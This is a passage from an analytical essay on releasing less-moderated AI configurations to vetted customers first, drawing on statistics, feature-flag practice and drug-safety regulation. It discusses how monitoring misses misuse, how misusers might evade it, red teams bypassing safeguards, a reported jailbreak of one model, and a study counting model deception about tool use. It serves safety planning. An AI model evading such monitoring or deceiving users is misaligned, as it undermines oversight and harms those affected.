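Providers may hear about harm done with their models only if someone reports it. A company may not notice that an intruder has copied its files, or may prefer to keep the theft quiet. Even a victim who goes to the police may not know that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. A provider can require approved customers to report incidents, but a customer who caused one has a strong reason not to report it.

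Reports can also arrive after the provider has deleted the relevant exchange. Suppose a customer obtains an exploit from the model on March 1 and uses it on April 20, and the victim discovers the attack in June. Under a 30-day retention rule, the provider would have deleted the exchange by the end of March unless it had been flagged. It might still have account records showing that the customer used the looser configuration on March 1, but not what the customer asked for.

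Anthropic has started adding an invisible watermark to text from its newer models because of EU transparency rules. Investigators could use the watermark to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a document, but it contains no information about the user or their organization, so it would not identify a particular customer.

### The privacy objection

Customers who handle confidential data resisted Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This overstates the regulation, which allows suppliers to store personal data under certain conditions. Meeting those conditions can still take a lot of work. Customers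 told Anthropic that adding another company that holds their data meant notifying all of their own customers and updating contracts.

Some information, such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, has stricter rules about who may see it. A reviewer at an AI company may have no right to read it, even for a good reason. Stored text is also a target for thieves. Text from a less-moderated cyber configuration could describe unpatched flaws at many companies and include working code to exploit them, and keeping it all in one place would make a break-in unusually damaging.

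Anthropic replied that it would use the data only for safety, not to train models. It also pointed to the small group of reviewers, the record of every access and the automatic deletion. These are meaningful protections against careless or curious employees. They do much less for a customer who must prevent outsiders from having a copy at all. The deletion rule also has exceptions for flagged content and legal requirements.

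The newer systems answer more of the objection, but not all of it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should get clear answers about where the provider stores the data, how long it keeps them and what it will do with them. Storage in the customer's own cloud answers the first question well, but the monitoring software still examines the text, and the customer has to trust that it passes on only what the provider has promised. Zero data retention also has legal limits. For example, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them.

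Customers also have to keep data they might otherwise have deleted, as The Stack notes about Anthropic's system. Under the older form of zero data retention, a law firm could arrange for no copy to remain anywhere after the model answered. Now the firm must pay for and protect another archive, and may have to hand it over in a lawsuit. A firm that cannot accept this could run an open model on its own computers, where it could remove the safeguards itself and no provider would monitor how the model was used.

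## What a limited group can and cannot show

Suppose a provider has given a less-moderated configuration to 200 approved customers, and each has used it for 500 sessions. Monitoring has found no misuse in these 100,000 sessions. The provider is considering a wider release that would bring ten million sessions, and wants to know how much misuse to expect.

### The rule of three

A limited rollout can easily miss rare misuse by chance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that 100,000 trials have about a 37% chance of producing no harmful result when the true rate is one in 100,000. At that rate, the provider's ten million sessions would include about 100 cases of misuse.

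The provider can work out how high the rate could be. Let p be the probability that a session involves misuse, and n the number of independent sessions. The chance that a session is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and the bound is:

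p ≈ 3/n

If a trial with n participants produces no cases, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. The rule is common in medicine, where a drug trial may include too few patients to reveal a rare side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

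With 100,000 sessions, the bound is 0.003%, or about 300 cases in ten million sessions. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero.

This calculation assumes that sessions are independent and equally likely to involve misuse, that monitoring catches every case, and that future sessions will resemble those in the trial. All of these assumptions are doubtful for an allowlist.

### Many sessions from few customers

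Sessions from the same customer tend to be alike. A company with a dishonest employee might produce dozens of cases of misuse, and an honest company none. After 499 harmless sessions from one customer, one more adds little information.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if two sessions from the same customer are no more alike than two from different customers, and 1 if all of a customer's sessions are alike. If each customer has m sessions, the usual correction is to divide the sample by the "design effect":

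Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 500 sessions per customer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9. The 100,000 sessions carry about as much information as 1,965 independent ones, so the bound rises to 3/1,965, or about 0.15%. At that rate, ten million sessions could include up to roughly 15,250 cases, instead of 300.

Running the trial for longer would barely increase the effective sample. Doubling the sessions per customer from 500 to 1,000 would raise it only from 1,965 to about 1,982, while doubling the number of customers would double it.

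The provider also has to guess the correlation, because a trial with no detected misuse has no cases to estimate it from. A correlation of 0.01 would give a bound of about 0.02%, and 0.5 would give about 0.75%. Past abuse of the standard version could suggest a plausible value, though misuse of the looser version may be more concentrated or less.

Kaur warns that using the design effect here is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each customer its own probability of misuse. With the same correlation of 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.04%, well below the design effect's 0.15% but still more than ten times the naive figure. The design effect probably overstates the bound in this example, but it is easy to calculate and correctly raises the naive figure.

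### Misuse that monitoring misses

When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A large trial with poor monitoring may find no harm because it would have missed most cases.

If monitoring catches only half the misuse, a clean record is compatible with twice as much of it. The bound in the example rises from about 0.15% to 0.31%, or about 30,500 cases in ten million sessions, which is about 100 times the naive estimate from the same trial.

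The provider cannot tell from a clean record how much misuse its monitoring misses. To estimate this, it could have its own staff imitate misusers and count how many attempts the monitoring catches. A small test would leave a lot of uncertainty. If monitoring caught 10 of 20 attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the bound would be about 0.56%.

Even a large test would measure detection of only the methods staff thought to try. Real misusers who know how monitoring works might evade it more successfully.

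### Counting customers instead of sessions

The provider can avoid guessing the correlation by counting misusers instead of sessions with misuse. With no detected misusers among 200 customers, the upper bound on the share of misusers is 3/200, or 1.5%. Another 10,000 customers from the same population could therefore include up to 150 misusers.

This calculation assumes that the monitoring would have caught each misuser at least once. That is plausible for someone who misuses the configuration every day, even if the monitors miss half of the sessions, but much less plausible for someone who carefully prepares one attack. If the monitors would have missed half of the misusers entirely, the bound would be 3%.

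For a cyber configuration, the number of people who misuse it may matter more than the number of sessions, since one customer with one effective exploit could do a lot of damage. For milder harms, such as abusive messages, the number of sessions probably matters more.

Small subgroups provide even less evidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 40 of the 200 customers are media companies and none is found misusing the model, up to 7.5% of media companies could still be misusers. A provider that wants to admit more media companies should use that figure rather than the 1.5% for the whole group.

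### Checking the results repeatedly

Providers rarely wait for a trial to end before looking at the results. They may find a problem, fix it, and start counting again. Even if the fixes don't work, a provider could eventually get a clean stretch by luck. If the true rate gives each stretch a 5% chance of being clean, the chance that at least one of ten stretches is clean is about 40%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for putting an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound stays valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until it falls below a chosen threshold.

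This answers a different question from the rule of three, one that is useful for a staged release. A provider may already know that its classifier sometimes blocks penetration testers and have a plan for handling complaints. Problems it hasn't thought of are a greater risk. If customers are still reporting new kinds of failure in the sixth month, the provider should expect a wider release to reveal many more.

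Li and colleagues extend the method to cases where an imperfect AI grader labels the failures, which lets the developer check fewer of them by hand. They also extend it to test groups that differ from the eventual users, but only when the developer knows how the groups differ, which a provider with an allowlist usually doesn't.

### Why more vetted customers do not solve the problem

A larger sample reduces the influence of luck, but not the bias from choosing unusual people. If the provider expanded its allowlist from 200 to 20,000 vetted customers and still found no misusers, the upper bound on the share of misusers would fall from 1.5% to 0.015%. This would be good evidence about vetted customers, but very little evidence about the people whom vetting had kept out.

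The amount of successful misuse depends on how many people attempt it and how often they succeed. If 1% of users attempt misuse and the remaining safeguards stop 90% of them, 0.1% of users succeed. If nobody attempts it, nobody succeeds, whether the safeguards would have stopped 90% of attempts or none. A trial without determined attackers therefore provides no evidence about their success rate. The rule of three cannot bound that rate, because the number of attackers tested is zero and 3/0 is undefined.

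Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on one population of requests puts no upper bound on the rate of harm in another, unless there is reason to believe the two are alike. The harmful requests might all come from people who were not in the test.

An allowlist selects unusual customers in other ways besides vetting. The first applicants may be firms that follow AI news closely and have lawyers to read the terms. Some approved customers never turn the configuration on. Those who use it know that the provider is watching a small group, so they may be more careful than they would be later. A public release would also attract people who had never considered misuse until they heard that the model would help.

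Selecting users can also make a configuration look more dangerous than it would be in general use. A classifier for offensive cyber content would flag a much larger share of requests from security firms than from the public, even if none of the firms misused the model.

How much this matters depends on what the provider plans to do next. If it has approved 200 security firms, they are a reasonable guide to another 200 approved under the same rules, but a poor guide to a release without vetting. Even the next 200 may differ, because the provider may have started with the firms it knew best.

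### What transfers to a wider release

Evidence about false positives, such as a blocked request from an honest penetration tester, transfers fairly well because honest testers elsewhere will make similar requests. False positives are also common enough for a small trial to measure. If the remaining safeguards wrongly blocked 4% of the sessions in the example, the provider could estimate that rate to within about one percentage point, even after correcting for correlation between similar sessions (0.1, as before). The same trial could not rule out 30,500 cases of misuse in ten million sessions.

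A trial is also a good way to learn what legitimate customers need. If half of the film studios on an allowlist ask for help with scenes of drug use, other studios probably want it too. Demand in one profession is weaker evidence of demand in another, so a provider should be careful about generalizing from security firms to hospitals.

What a limited group reveals about faults in the monitoring should apply well to a wider release, because many of these faults have nothing to do with anyone's intentions. If the system fails to record which customer sent a request, or sends alerts to an inbox that nobody reads, an honest customer's traffic can reveal the fault. But some faults appear only under heavy traffic, such as a queue of alerts that grows faster than reviewers can clear it.

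*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), provides some evidence on how well past use predicts later behavior. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. They counted how often the model misbehaved, for example by producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving users about its tool use. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, apparently because the simulation did not reproduce the real service closely enough.

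The predictions were less accurate when the conversations came from a different population. The average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Even this old and unrepresentative sample was informative, which is encouraging for ordinary use.

A provider could use a similar method before loosening a safeguard, by running old requests through the less-moderated configuration and examining the answers without sending them to anyone. But old requests come from people who expected the standard version. Someone who knows that a model refuses to write exploits may not ask for one until the safeguard is gone. Williams and colleagues also caution that their forecasts depend on the traffic staying similar, and that a sample of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten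 million.

Evidence from a limited group is least reliable for predicting deliberate misuse after a wider release. The image generator Stable Diffusion went through beta testing before its open release in August 2022. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the testing reportedly did not include attempts to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Within months of the release, online communities had formed to make such images.

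Better testing might have revealed part of the risk, but not the methods of misuse that did not exist yet. DreamBooth, a technique published in September 2022, let users train an image generator to depict a particular person using three to five photographs. People misusing the generator could then target private individuals as well as celebrities.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2, another image generator, four months before Stable Diffusion. OpenAI used independent red teams, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of specific people. But OpenAI also filtered the training data and kept the model on its own servers, so this comparison cannot show how much the red teams contributed.

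### How outside testing helps

Red teams can stand in for the determined attackers that an allowlist excludes. A provider can ask them to bypass its remaining safeguards, evade its monitoring, or use an approved account for something its terms forbid. These tests give the provider some evidence of how often such attempts succeed, which it could not get from 200 honest customers.

One good red-team campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine test questions. Kaur gives an invented example of a campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failed campaign is therefore nine times as likely with the acceptable model as with the unsafe one. If the unsafe model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 questions and the acceptable one once in 2,000, a fixed list of questions would need about 4,400 answers, all harmless,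 to provide equally strong evidence.

A campaign can have a high success rate and still be uninformative. If it would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 85% against an acceptable one, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely with the acceptable model. A provider should try the same campaign on models it already knows to be unsafe and on models it knows to be acceptable, and publish both sets of results.

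Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one after reading the last answer, has made one attempt. To make a second, someone has to start again without using anything learned in the first. A provider that reports "100 failed attacks" may have done only one independent test.

Outside tests can also show what an attacker might achieve with fewer safeguards. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network that the UK's AI Security Institute used to test Claude Mythos Preview. The model completed all 32 steps, from finding out about the network to taking it over, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result may overstate what the model could do against a well-protected company.

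Red-team tests don't measure how many people will try to misuse the public release. Suppose red teams succeed in 2% of their attempts. If 1,000 people each make one similar attempt on the public release, about 20 will succeed, compared with about 1,000 if 50,000 people try. The provider could estimate how many people are interested from requests that the standard version blocks, but it would have to guess how many more would try once the blocks were gone.

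Testers have limited time and may overlook methods that a larger public finds quickly. Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, despite its bounty program. Outside tests are more credible because the provider benefits from a favorable result, but they have the same limits if the provider gives testers only a few days or a different version of the system.

### What the Glasswing companies gained

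A limited release can also show whether a model helps the people it is meant for. Mosk's study, published in November 2026, is mainly about whether early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing helped companies find flaws in their software, and how outside researchers and attackers responded.

Mosk compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese ones from October 2025 to September 2026, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The main outcome is the number of flaws in a company's products that became public each month. Anthropic's terms barred the Chinese companies from all its models, so they could not gain access partway through the study. Comparing the change in one group with the change in the other removes any constant difference between them, such as the Glasswing companies' much larger size.

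Disclosures by the Glasswing companies rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or about 36 additional flaws per company each month. Mosk also tried several other comparisons. The estimates are in log points, which the last column converts to approximate percentages:

| Comparison | Estimate (log points) | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, with Chinese companies | 0.784 | +120% |
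| Without Google | 0.691 | +100% |
| Without the Linux Foundation | 0.872 | +140% |
| With a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% |
| With 26 large non-Chinese companies, through May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
| Imaginary launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | No clear change |

Leaving out Google lowered the estimate the most, and leaving out the Linux Foundation raised it the most. The result therefore does not depend on any one company.

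Claude Opus 4.6 is a more serious complication. Anthropic released it in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. The Chinese companies could not use it either, so some of the apparent benefit of Mythos Preview might have come from Opus. When Mosk allowed for a separate change at the Glasswing companies from February onward, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. This may be too low, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and the calculation includes any benefit from that early use in the February change.

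The comparison with large non-Chinese companies gives a smaller and less certain increase of about 40%. These companies are more like the Glasswing partners, but some may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the program in June, so Mosk could include only the first two months after the launch. The increase over the Chinese companies was also smaller in those months than later. Access probably helped the partners find more flaws, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than the main estimate suggests.

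Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their previous level, so the additional flaws were not mostly trivial. Companies did not take longer to fix the flaws that outsiders reported. However, Mosk could count only flaws that became public. Anthropic reported that its partners had found many more, so repairs may still have been falling behind.

None of this measures misuse of Mythos Preview. Mosk examined only attacks that exploited flaws in the companies' own products. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies, and the number of exploited flaws did not clearly change relative to the large non-Chinese companies. This suggests that disclosing more flaws did not cause a large increase in attacks. If an employee at a Glasswing company had used the model to break into another firm,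 the study would probably not have detected it.

The study also does not isolate the effect of looser safeguards. At launch, companies outside the program had no version of Mythos, so the study compares a new model with older or less capable ones. A provider deciding whether to remove a safeguard would need to compare the same model with and without it.

The 13 companies Anthropic chose included makers of the world's most widely used operating systems, browsers and cloud services, and many had large security teams. A small software company might find just as many flaws for its size but lack the staff to fix them. Software companies often avoid an unrepresentative group by choosing at random who gets a new feature first, but doing so here would have conflicted with favoring critical defenders.

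Wider access could also change the benefit. Independent researchers who had previously studied only the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in software from other non-Chinese companies. Companies without access therefore seem to have benefited indirectly, as researchers moved to software where they faced less competition from the model. If every software company had access, researchers would have less software of this kind to move to.

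## What software feature flags teach

Software companies also release new functions to a few users first. They usually do this with a feature flag, a switch that turns a function on for some users without a new release of the software. AI providers can use many of the same tools, but not all of the practice applies to them, because most software faults are accidents and the worst misuse of a less-moderated configuration is deliberate.

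### How a flag works

A program with a feature flag contains both the old and the new version of a function. Each time someone uses the function, the program checks a rule to decide which version to run for that person. If the company stores the rule outside the program's code, it can change who gets the new version without installing anything.

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang and colleagues, 2015) describes a large system of this kind, called Gatekeeper. Its rules can check a user's country, language or device, or whether the user works at Facebook. Gatekeeper can then turn on a feature for a percentage of the users who meet the conditions. A simple way to select 5% of Canadian users would be to choose those whose account numbers end in 00 to 04, so the same people would get the new version every time.

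A typical Facebook launch starts with the engineers who built the feature, then expands to 1%, 10% and 100% of employees. It might then reach 5% of users in one region, and finally 1%, 10% and 100% of users worldwide. An AI provider that limits a configuration to approved accounts in one region uses the same kind of rule, without the percentages.

Some flags let the user choose a version with each request, as OpenAI's Daybreak switch does. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, warns that curious or malicious users may change such a setting themselves. The provider therefore has to check that the account is approved for the version requested.

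### Temporary and permanent flags

Hodgson, a software consultant, distinguishes flags by their purpose and how long they last. Release flags hide unfinished or untested functions, and companies should usually remove them within a week or two. Permission flags give certain users, such as paying customers, features that others don't get, and can last for years. Emergency off switches let staff quickly turn off a nonessential function. One online retailer Hodgson advised used such switches to simplify its purchasing pages just before a popular product went on sale.

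An allowlist can work as a release flag or a permission flag. If the provider intends to release a configuration more widely, it should be collecting evidence for that decision and set a date for making it. If the configuration will only ever suit vetted security firms, the list can reasonably stay for years. Daybreak Red looks more like a permission flag, since OpenAI has built a standing application process around it. Calling such a program a "staged rollout" could lead customers to expect a wider release that isn't planned.

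### A canary release, step by step

In a canary release, a company gives a new version to a small random share of users and watches for problems before giving it to more. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas.

Suppose a photo app has a million users, and on a normal day 0.5% of them get an error when they upload a picture. The company gives a new upload function to a random 1%, or 10,000 people. If the new function works as well as the old one, about 50 of those people should get an error on the first day, and chance alone will rarely push the number above 64.

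Before starting, the company decides to turn the new function off if more than 75 of the 10,000 people get an error. A harmless update would exceed that limit less than once in 1,000 releases. If a fault doubled the error rate, about 100 people would get an error, and the count would exceed 75 about 99% of the time. The company would then switch everyone back to the old function. About 50 additional people would have had a failed upload, instead of 5,000 if everyone had received the new function at once. If 75 or fewer people get an error, the company expands the rollout to 10% of users and checks again.

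The company should set the rule in advance because a team that has worked on something for months can easily find an excuse for 80 errors. It should also compare the 10,000 users with people using the old function on the same day, since a network problem could raise the error rate for both groups.

Now suppose the new function has a different fault, which permanently deletes the photos of one user in 50,000. The fault has an 82% chance of affecting nobody in the canary group, but a full release would destroy the photos of about 20 people. The company would need to expose about 150,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, by the rule of three.

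It would also have to look for deleted photos specifically, because one more error among 50 would not stand out. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, give a formula for the number of users, n, needed in each of two groups to detect a change in a measurement:

n = 16σ² / (Δ²μ²)

Here μ is the measurement's normal average, σ is its standard deviation and Δ is the change as a fraction of that average. If the app's 0.5% error rate doubles, n is about 3,200. The deletion fault raises the error rate by only 0.4% of its normal value, so n is about 200 million, far more users than the app has.

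### Rollouts at Facebook and Microsoft

Facebook automated much of this process. For each setting, engineers could specify where to test a change, what to measure and which results would fail it. A test might start on 20 servers and then move to thousands. Tang and colleagues report that the canary process took about ten minutes, after which a change reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses canary tests, and its podcast episode *Trust But Canary* (2026) argues that safeguards matter more now that AI helps developers work faster.

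Releasing a feature to 1% of users does not always limit the harm to those users. Maurer's *Fail at Scale* describes an experimental service that normally answers in a millisecond but starts taking a full second. Requests from the 1% of users who have it could tie up so much capacity that the other 99% can't use the site. Facebook therefore tried even small experiments on a few servers first. The problem is worse for a less-moderated AI configuration, because the people harmed by its misuse may not be the provider's customers.

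Xia and colleagues describe how Microsoft added control groups to its rollouts. The company released software to successively larger groups, called rings, and within each ring it randomly chose who got the new version. Larger rings could reveal smaller changes:

| Ring | Users | Usual length | Change it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | About 10% |
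| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | About 1–3% |
| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | About 0.5% |

Microsoft could set its system to shut down a rollout automatically if an important measure became much worse. Xia and colleagues found that 35% of the Office rollouts they examined significantly changed a basic measure, such as the crash rate, in the first two rings. The change was clear within three days in 79% of those cases.

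The control groups also corrected for misleading feedback. When Microsoft tested a new default view for Word on Android phones, most volunteers who sent comments liked it. But engagement rose only among people who created or edited documents, about 30% of the total, and fell among those who only read them, so Microsoft redesigned the feature. An AI provider that hears mostly from its busiest approved customers could be misled in the same way.

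Automatic stopping rules can block safe changes, because every additional check is another chance of a false alarm. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* gives a hypothetical case in which a safe change passes three checks 86% of the time, but six only 23% of the time. Most of the drop comes from one unreliable check, and skipping it raises the figure to 76%. Meta finds such checks by running them on a change to a setting that no program uses, so any alarm must be false. An AI provider could similarly test its misuse alarms by comparing two groups of customers whose safeguards are identical.

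### Knight Capital's reused flag

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it had reused a flag and one of its technicians had missed a server. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight had written new code for its order router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors that would start that day. The router splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. To activate the new code, Knight reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. The company had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

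Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The flag on the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had traded all the shares the customers wanted. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had resulted in more than four million trades.

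Installing the code in stages did not help because the new program's orders didn't start until August 1. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled," but they generally did not read that type of message.

Knight then made the problem worse by trying to reverse the update. It removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. A company can't safely return to an old version without checking that it works with the rest of the system.

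The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. It also criticized Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

The security company CrowdStrike was already staging some of its releases when a faulty update crashed its customers' Windows computers on July 19, 2024. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), new versions of Falcon, its software that watches computers for signs of attack, went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the separate files that told Falcon what suspicious behavior to look for did not go through these stages.

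CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in one of those files. The file's rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The first file of this type, in March, and three more in April worked because their rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never read it. A new rule in July required a specific value, so the program tried to read the missing item and Windows crashed. The company's automated check had approved the file because the check was also written for 21 items.

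CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. People initially had to fix those by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online. A canary release would probably have caught the fault after crashing only a small fraction as many computers, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. CrowdStrike has since added canary tests and successive rings for these files, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

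The successful updates in March and April were no evidence that the 21st item was safe to use, because none of them used it. Similarly, an AI trial without determined attackers is no evidence that the configuration is safe against them.

### What AI providers can borrow

CrowdStrike's experience is a good reason to stage changes to settings as well as to models. A provider leaves the same gap if it tests a new model for months, then loosens a classifier for every approved customer in one evening. Microsoft's Azure cloud tries to avoid this by moving all code and configuration changes through monitored stages, according to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*. Even when a provider needs to act quickly, for instance because a new jailbreak is spreading, a ten-minute canary could reveal that a stricter classifier blocks almost every request.

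Knight's mistake could also happen with permissions. Suppose a provider runs a pilot with a model that can explain malware and labels the approved accounts "cyber access." A year later, it uses the same label for a model that writes exploits. Any pilot account that still has the label would get the new model without a new review. The provider can avoid this by giving each configuration its own label and deleting labels it no longer uses.

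Hodgson describes teams that put expiration dates on their flags, and even "time bombs" that make a test fail if an expired flag is still there. Expiration dates on customers' approvals would likewise keep old approvals from lingering, but a provider should give plenty of warning, because a security team might otherwise lose access while responding to an attack.

Fast off switches are useful for AI too, but providers should plan for the switch failing. Facebook's servers kept copies of their settings and used them if the central system went down. That is sensible for most website features, but a server with an old copy of an allowlist might keep serving a customer the provider has just removed. An AI service that can't confirm a customer's approval should return to standard safeguards, even though honest customers will sometimes lose the looser version during an outage.

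Providers can also use control groups among customers they have already vetted. A provider with 200 approved customers could give the configuration to a random 100 now and the rest a month later. If the first group completed more legitimate work than the second that month, the configuration would be a more likely explanation than something that affected both groups, such as a widely publicized software flaw. Some defenders would have to wait, so the provider might give those with an urgent need access right away.

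### Why providers rarely choose users at random

A canary release is representative of all users when the people who receive it are chosen at random. If an AI provider gave a less-moderated configuration to a random 1% of the public, the trial would include some people whom vetting would exclude, but it would also give them the restricted capability.

Hodgson calls a release to chosen insiders a "Champagne Brunch," to distinguish it from a canary release to a random group. Project Glasswing fits this definition. For a configuration that writes working exploits, choosing the users is probably right, even though a chosen group provides weaker evidence than a random one. A random trial is easier to justify for a milder change, such as allowing more profanity in fiction, where a few bad outcomes would do limited harm.

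Random selection is also easy to get around when people badly want access. If a service selects 1% of accounts and anyone can open a new one, a person with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one selected, and a person with 300 has a 95% chance. Hardly anyone would open 300 accounts to try a new upload button, but a criminal might do so to get a model that writes exploits. The provider could require proof of identity, but it would then have to vet everyone who wants to be eligible.

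### Delayed and deliberate harm

Crashes and failed uploads are easy to count and often appear within minutes or days. Misuse can take months to discover, so a rollout stage long enough for most software faults to appear could end before anyone sees the first sign of misuse.

Passing one stage of a rollout is weaker evidence about the next stage for a less-moderated model than for ordinary software, because misusers, unlike software bugs, can adapt to monitoring and fixes. A misuser who knows that a trial lasts 30 days can send harmless requests until day 31. People may also change their methods after the provider blocks one.

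Stopping rules need to change as well. A photo app can tolerate 50 errors and react to 76, but a single serious attack may justify suspending a cyber configuration. A provider could keep numerical limits for frequent problems, such as blocked legitimate requests. It could also commit in advance to pausing after one confirmed case of severe misuse, though this works only if it finds out about the misuse.

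The biggest difference from feature flags is that a provider cannot roll back a harmful output that someone has already obtained. Turning off the configuration stops it from producing new exploits but does not delete one that a criminal has saved. CrowdStrike's customers at least knew that their computers had crashed and could repair them. If an AI provider still has a record of the exploit, it can tell the software's maker about the flaw. A patch may then prevent further attacks, but it would not undo a break-in or recover stolen files.

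A provider's ability to turn off access quickly is therefore only part of the protection. If a customer can get a working exploit in 20 minutes, a switch that takes effect in 15 seconds will prevent it only if someone recognizes the misuse within those 20 minutes.

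## What restricted distribution of medicines teaches

Some medicines also cause irreversible harm, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricts how companies may sell the most dangerous of them. It can limit who prescribes such a drug and which pharmacies stock it, and it can require patients to take certain steps before each supply. The FDA has run such programs for decades and has loosened or ended several of them.

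### Why a regulator approves a drug with conditions

A drug that badly injures a few patients may be the only one that helps others. Clozapine treats people with severe schizophrenia whose symptoms persist on other medicines. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a potentially fatal shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells. Banning clozapine would leave those patients without a treatment that works, and selling it freely would cause deaths that regular blood tests can prevent. When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it required patients to have these tests to get the drug.

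Thalidomide was a harder case. Around 1960, doctors in many countries prescribed it as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. By the 1990s, doctors knew that it relieved a painful complication of leprosy. People with AIDS were also importing it through buyers' clubs, with no control over who took it, so refusing approval would not have kept it out of the United States.

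In July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, together with a distribution program run by the drug's manufacturer, Celgene. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and pharmacies could dispense only four weeks' supply at a time. The program drew on the blood-test rule for clozapine and on an earlier effort to prevent pregnancies among women taking the acne drug isotretinoin, and it became a model for later programs.

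### The 2007 law

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, a safety program for a medicine with serious risks. The FDA requires one when the label alone is not enough to keep a drug's benefits greater than its risks, according to its *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*. The manufacturer designs, runs and assesses the program, and the FDA must approve it.

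According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), before requiring a REMS for a new drug, the FDA must consider how many people will probably use it and for how long, how serious their disease is, how much the drug should help, how serious and common its side effects are, and whether its active ingredient is new. The FDA can also impose a REMS on a drug already on the market if new safety information appears.

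Some programs require little more than a leaflet for patients. The strictest contain "elements to assure safe use," which the FDA may impose only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. The law allows six:

- Prescribers need particular training, experience or certification.
- Pharmacies and others that dispense the drug need certification.
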